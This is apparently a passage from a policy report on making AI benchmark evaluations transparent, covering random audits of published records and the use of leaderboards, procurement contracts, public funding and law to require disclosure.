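The short core seems most important, because it makes checking practical. Ten facts that an auditor compares with the logs are more useful than 40 that nobody reads. The auditor also doesn't have to check every record. Suppose a company publishes 40 records and four contain a false entry. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 70% chance of selecting at least one of the four. The company doesn't know which ten the auditor will choose, so it has a reason to get all 40 right.

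Automatic records partly address the complaint about intention and execution, because the facts come from the run itself. A dishonest publisher could still edit the file or leave out unfavorable runs. Maple and colleagues recommend time stamps and secure copies held by a third party, which would make this harder. Software also can't recover facts that nobody published, as the many empty fields in Ghosh and colleagues' records show.

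Under an explain-or-comply rule, a publisher either completes a field or says why not. An "unknown" entry also needs a reason. MLCommons' treatment of its results by hazard is a good model. MLCommons states what is missing, why, and that publishing it later would require a proper margin of error. "Withheld for safety reasons" would have been much less informative.

### Who could require it

Voluntary adoption is the quickest way to start, and it lets people try different forms before one becomes fixed. But publishers with the least evidence to report have the least reason to join. Developers had filled in none of the basic fields in the cases where Ghosh and colleagues could compare them with outside evaluators. A voluntary standard is therefore most useful for finding out which fields work.

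Journals, conferences and leaderboards can make disclosure a condition of publication. Leaderboards are probably the best place to begin, because an operator that runs the tests already has the settings and can publish them with the score. If companies submit their own results, the operator can refuse to list a score without the required disclosure. But the largest companies may not care about a particular leaderboard and can publish elsewhere.

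Buyers have more leverage if the contract is large enough. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant to support procurement, release decisions or regulation has to come with an explanation of why it includes each hazard and what it leaves out. A public agency could require this in its contracts and ask for results that match its intended use. If every agency wrote its own form, sellers would have more paperwork, so a shared core of requirements would help them too.

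Public funding offers similar leverage. Agarwal and Jain, who work at an Indian government agency, looked at the 12 organizations that India's national AI program supports in building models. They found no public scores for ten of them in the eight areas they studied. Some of these organizations may not have finished a model yet. In return for substantial public computing support, Agarwal and Jain suggest that developers could have to:

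- report scores on a specified set of benchmarks, which the program would review regularly;
- disclose the benchmark version, harness, prompts and tools;
- have a third party run at least some of the tests;
- repeat the evaluations when they update a model;
- publish documentation of their methods.

The proposal is reasonable because the public is paying and most of the items would be fairly cheap. The riskiest part is the specified set of benchmarks, because no benchmark for Indian languages has become a common standard, and a poor choice could push developers toward the wrong goals, as Branford and Kraft fear. A small common set, plus tests that each developer chooses and justifies, would allow some comparison without deciding in advance what every model is for.

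Only a law can bind companies that refuse every other route. But laws are slow to change, a serious problem if the fields need revision every year. A law could require disclosure in general terms and leave the list of fields to a standards body. NFHA's letter asks NIST to "require" several kinds of documentation, but NIST's guidance is voluntary, so those requirements would bind companies only if a contract or a law imposed them.

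The same reporting burden doesn't make sense for every system. ISED wants disclosure to be proportionate to a system's risk and possible impact, and NFHA wants stricter standards for areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice. A model that suggests recipes could have a one-page record, while one that screens tenants should also have results by protected group, human review of the raw data and monitoring after release.
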